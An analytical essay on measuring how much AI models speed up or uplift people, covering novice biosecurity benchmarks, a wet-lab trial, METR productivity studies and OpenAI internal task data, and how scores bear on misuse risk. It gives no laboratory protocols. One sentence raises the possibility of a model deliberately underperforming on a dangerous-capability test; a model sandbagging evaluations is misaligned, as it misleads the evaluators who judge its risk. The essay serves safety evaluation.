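In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with backgrounds in science or engineering, did the coding tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition throughout. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

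Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points.

On the virology test VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but lost on a molecular biology test, 25.3% to 32.5%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had ample time, so the models may not account for all of the novices' lead. The results on the written tests also depend on just ten people, some of whom may have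 been unusually good at using models.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, they scored 60.5% to the novices' 42.2%. On VCT, o3 alone had scored 43.8%, about 39 points more than novices with a search engine. Novices with models gained about 23 of those points.

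Some of the loss seems to come from novices' trouble recognizing good advice. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense when the model knows more than the user. But 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When participants with access to models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

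The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early, so the leak may explain part of the novices' lead.

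Uplift depends heavily on the control group's tools, as the one benchmark without uplift shows. In that benchmark, a long virology design task, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Every participant had received the key published paper, so the models could add little by finding information. The researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

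### Novices in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

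Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant gain, but it could not rule out that models more than doubled the success rate.

The interval for the difference, about −10 to +7 points, looks more reassuring. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial's results are compatible with that ratio but not with a 15-point gain, so whether the forecasters overestimated uplift or only how often novices succeed depends on the measure used.

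So few people succeeded that the main comparison had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Given the success rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on individual tasks were more favorable to the models. Active Site reports that the group with models did better on four of the five, including cell culture (69% vs. 55%) and virus production (18% vs. 12%), and slightly worse on molecular cloning (16% vs. 18%). None of these differences was significant among all participants, but the difference in cell culture was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

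Participants with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has passed the earlier ones. A few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step.

The participants' records suggest where the models' help fell short. Models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but asked for the right ones about as often, so they evidently couldn't tell when the advice was wrong. Two fifths of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is a manual skill people learn by watching.

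### Do benchmarks overstate uplift, or do trials understate it?

The case against benchmarks rests on comparing scores with results. Models had outscored expert virologists before the Active Site trial began, but they made no clear difference to whether participants finished the core tasks. Similarly, METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

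The trials may understate uplift. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using models, and they could not study the tasks outside sessions or ask anyone for help. Models have also improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The results of such trials also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the results came out about six months after it ended. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, recommends in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* running new trials every six months or so to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. He considers the shortage of people who can organize them a bigger obstacle than the cost.

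Both biology studies used models from the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age can't explain why the results differed so much. The models raised novices' accuracy on tests about 3.4-fold, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 if the baseline was 5%. In the laboratory, the estimate was 1.4-fold, with an interval whose upper end was 2.6. The intervals barely overlap, so the tests probably overstated how much models could help novices in a laboratory in 2025.

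Critics of old trials are right on the separate question of how much today's models help. Repeating the laboratory trial would be informative whatever the result. If novices still rarely finished, despite much better models and more practice in using them, the bottleneck would have to be a skill that the written tests don't measure.

### Why expert uplift is hard to measure

A superhuman score is better evidence of uplift for experts than for novices, because experts know what to ask, notice many wrong answers, already have the practical skills and have less to learn. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and an expert can do nine of them while a novice can do two. If a model teaches the step the expert is missing, the expert can finish the project, but the novice still has seven steps to learn. A model that teaches only the steps the expert already knows helps the novice but not the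 expert.

An employer cares about the uplift to its own staff. Someone assessing the risk of misuse has to consider both novices, who are far more numerous, and people with partial training, who are closer to succeeding. A trial that finds little uplift in novices doesn't show that people with partial training also gain little.

Experts are scarce and differ widely in ability, which makes comparisons between groups imprecise. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 20 experts in each group has a margin of error of about 12 points. The estimate is more precise if all 40 experts work once with the model and once without it, as Zhang and colleagues' ten non-scientists did. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 4 points. This design requires two tasks of equal difficulty, and half of the experts should start with the model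 so that practice doesn't favor one condition.

Many experts now refuse to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how this undermined a trial that METR began in August 2025. METR had found in a smaller trial that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. In the new trial, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for some of their tasks.

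Becker and colleagues believe that this biases the estimated speed-up downwards, because the developers who benefit most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up. Suppose AI made half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If only the second group took part, the estimated speed-up would be 1.2. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who volunteered. Task timings also became unreliable once developers ran several AI agents at once.

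### METR's pilot with two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. This pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which means they got there 1.8 times as fast.

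The figure describes the advantage of one model over another. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, and the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make people 2.7 times as fast as they are without AI. But the pilot didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up. An older model is still a realistic control, because researchers who lost access to the newest model would go back to the previous one rather than work by hand.

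The pilot measured active human time, so the 1.8-fold speed-up could partly reflect work that the model did while its user was busy elsewhere. That saves the user time, but it doesn't mean that the project was finished in 55% of the time. The pilot also used only one task, with a result that a program can measure (the script's running time), so it can't show whether the speed-up holds for work such as choosing which experiment to run.

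Output statistics need no control group but are easy to misread. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers. As in the analyst example, his figure is far below 8 because people write much more code when it takes less effort, and the additional code is worth less.

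### OpenAI's internal research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on ordinary research work inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

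*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases the time-horizon comparison mentioned earlier on these data and similar data from Google. Naam also finds that the gap at an 80% success rate, which is more than 30-fold, is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in Naam's analysis. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. In seven months the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. Most of the progress came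 on long tasks, which hardly affects the 80% horizon.

Naam also responds to the objection that some internal tasks are impossible. If a fifth of them can't be completed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as missing data or a bad idea, even a perfect agent completes only 80%. Scoring the agents on the remaining four fifths would raise the October horizons to about 46 minutes at 80% success and 4.4 hours at 50%. Benchmark designers remove the impossible tasks they find, so comparing benchmark results with results on internal tasks that include impossible ones is unfair to the agents.

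These corrections shrink the gap but don't close it. According to METR's November update, recent models complete tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours, which is still nine times 4.4 hours. Benchmark horizons therefore seem to overstate how much research work agents can finish alone, though by less than the ratio at 80% suggests.

OpenAI's figures don't measure uplift, because they count only tasks that agents finish without help. If an agent does six hours of work and a researcher spends ten minutes fixing the result, the task counts as a failure even though the researcher saved most of a day. A task that the agent finishes counts as a success even if the researcher needs three hours to check the work, which makes the saving much smaller. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. A much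 better measure of uplift would compare the human time each task took, including checking and repairs, with an estimate of the time it would have taken without AI.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Low scores are more informative about misuse risk than high ones. If a model can't answer questions about the knowledge a dangerous project requires, it can't pass that knowledge on, however skilled its users are. A model that answers them all has met one of several conditions for uplift, and the others depend on its users and their circumstances.

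A score below expert level can change an evaluator's estimate of risk more than a score at or above it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives dangerous uplift. Of the models that give such uplift, 95% would reach expert level on the test, but so would 60% of the models that don't. The estimated chance of dangerous uplift falls to 3% if the new model scores below expert level, but rises only to 28% if it reaches that level.

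A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator has tried seriously to get the model's best performance, including with tools and repeated attempts, and has reason to think the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The test also has to be no harder than the real bottleneck, or a model could fail it and still be useful. Users may also get more from a model than a single prompt does, as the novices seem to have done on Humanity's Last Exam, so a score just below the threshold is not low enough.

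Developers can no longer get this kind of reassurance from leading models' virology scores, because those models have all passed the expert level on tests such as VCT. To rule out danger now, a developer has to show that one of the other conditions is not met, for example with a trial in which people who use the model gain little. Such a trial can only exclude gains larger than the upper end of its interval. Active Site's result makes large gains for novices with mid-2025 models unlikely, but it cannot rule out danger from a model released in late 2026. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

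The trial did measure a baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial found, say, a 15-point gain over the internet alone, evaluators could compare it directly with the 2025 result. Until such trials exist for current models, a superhuman score justifies precautions because it removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but evaluators should not report it as proof that the model makes people dangerous.

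### When the model works alone

Uplift has a clear meaning only while people do a substantial part of the work. As models take over whole tasks, evaluators can ask what the person adds. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices working with models scored about 24 points lower than the models alone. Once people reliably make the result worse, their score with the model reflects their habits more than the model's usefulness. The evaluator then learns more by running the model alone and recording its success rate, its cost and how often someone had to step in.

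The natural comparison is then with the best existing method, since this doesn't require a human baseline. OpenAI made this comparison in a laboratory study, where a model proposed improvements to a routine procedure using fixed prompts and no human guidance. Across three validation experiments, the combined changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient as the standard version. People still carried out the experiments, and OpenAI notes that the gains are specific to its set-up. The comparison also doesn't show how much a scientist could have improved the procedure with the same number of experiments, because a standard procedure is designed to work in many laboratories and may leave a lot of room for improvement in any one of them.

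Delegation also changes the inference about risk, because a user who hands over a whole task no longer has to ask the right questions or recognize good advice. This greatly weakens two of the protections against misuse in the novice studies. Physical work remains a barrier as long as it needs human hands, but Hong and colleagues point out that their trial doesn't cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

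Evaluators can try to measure whether a whole organization's results arrive faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted this with unusual access to the company. Anthropic redacted parts of the public report to avoid helping other developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can look at public records instead, as Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did for METR in August 2026 when they checked whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had sped up. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it also rises when more people and money enter a field, so the evaluator has to estimate how many discoveries would have happened without AI.
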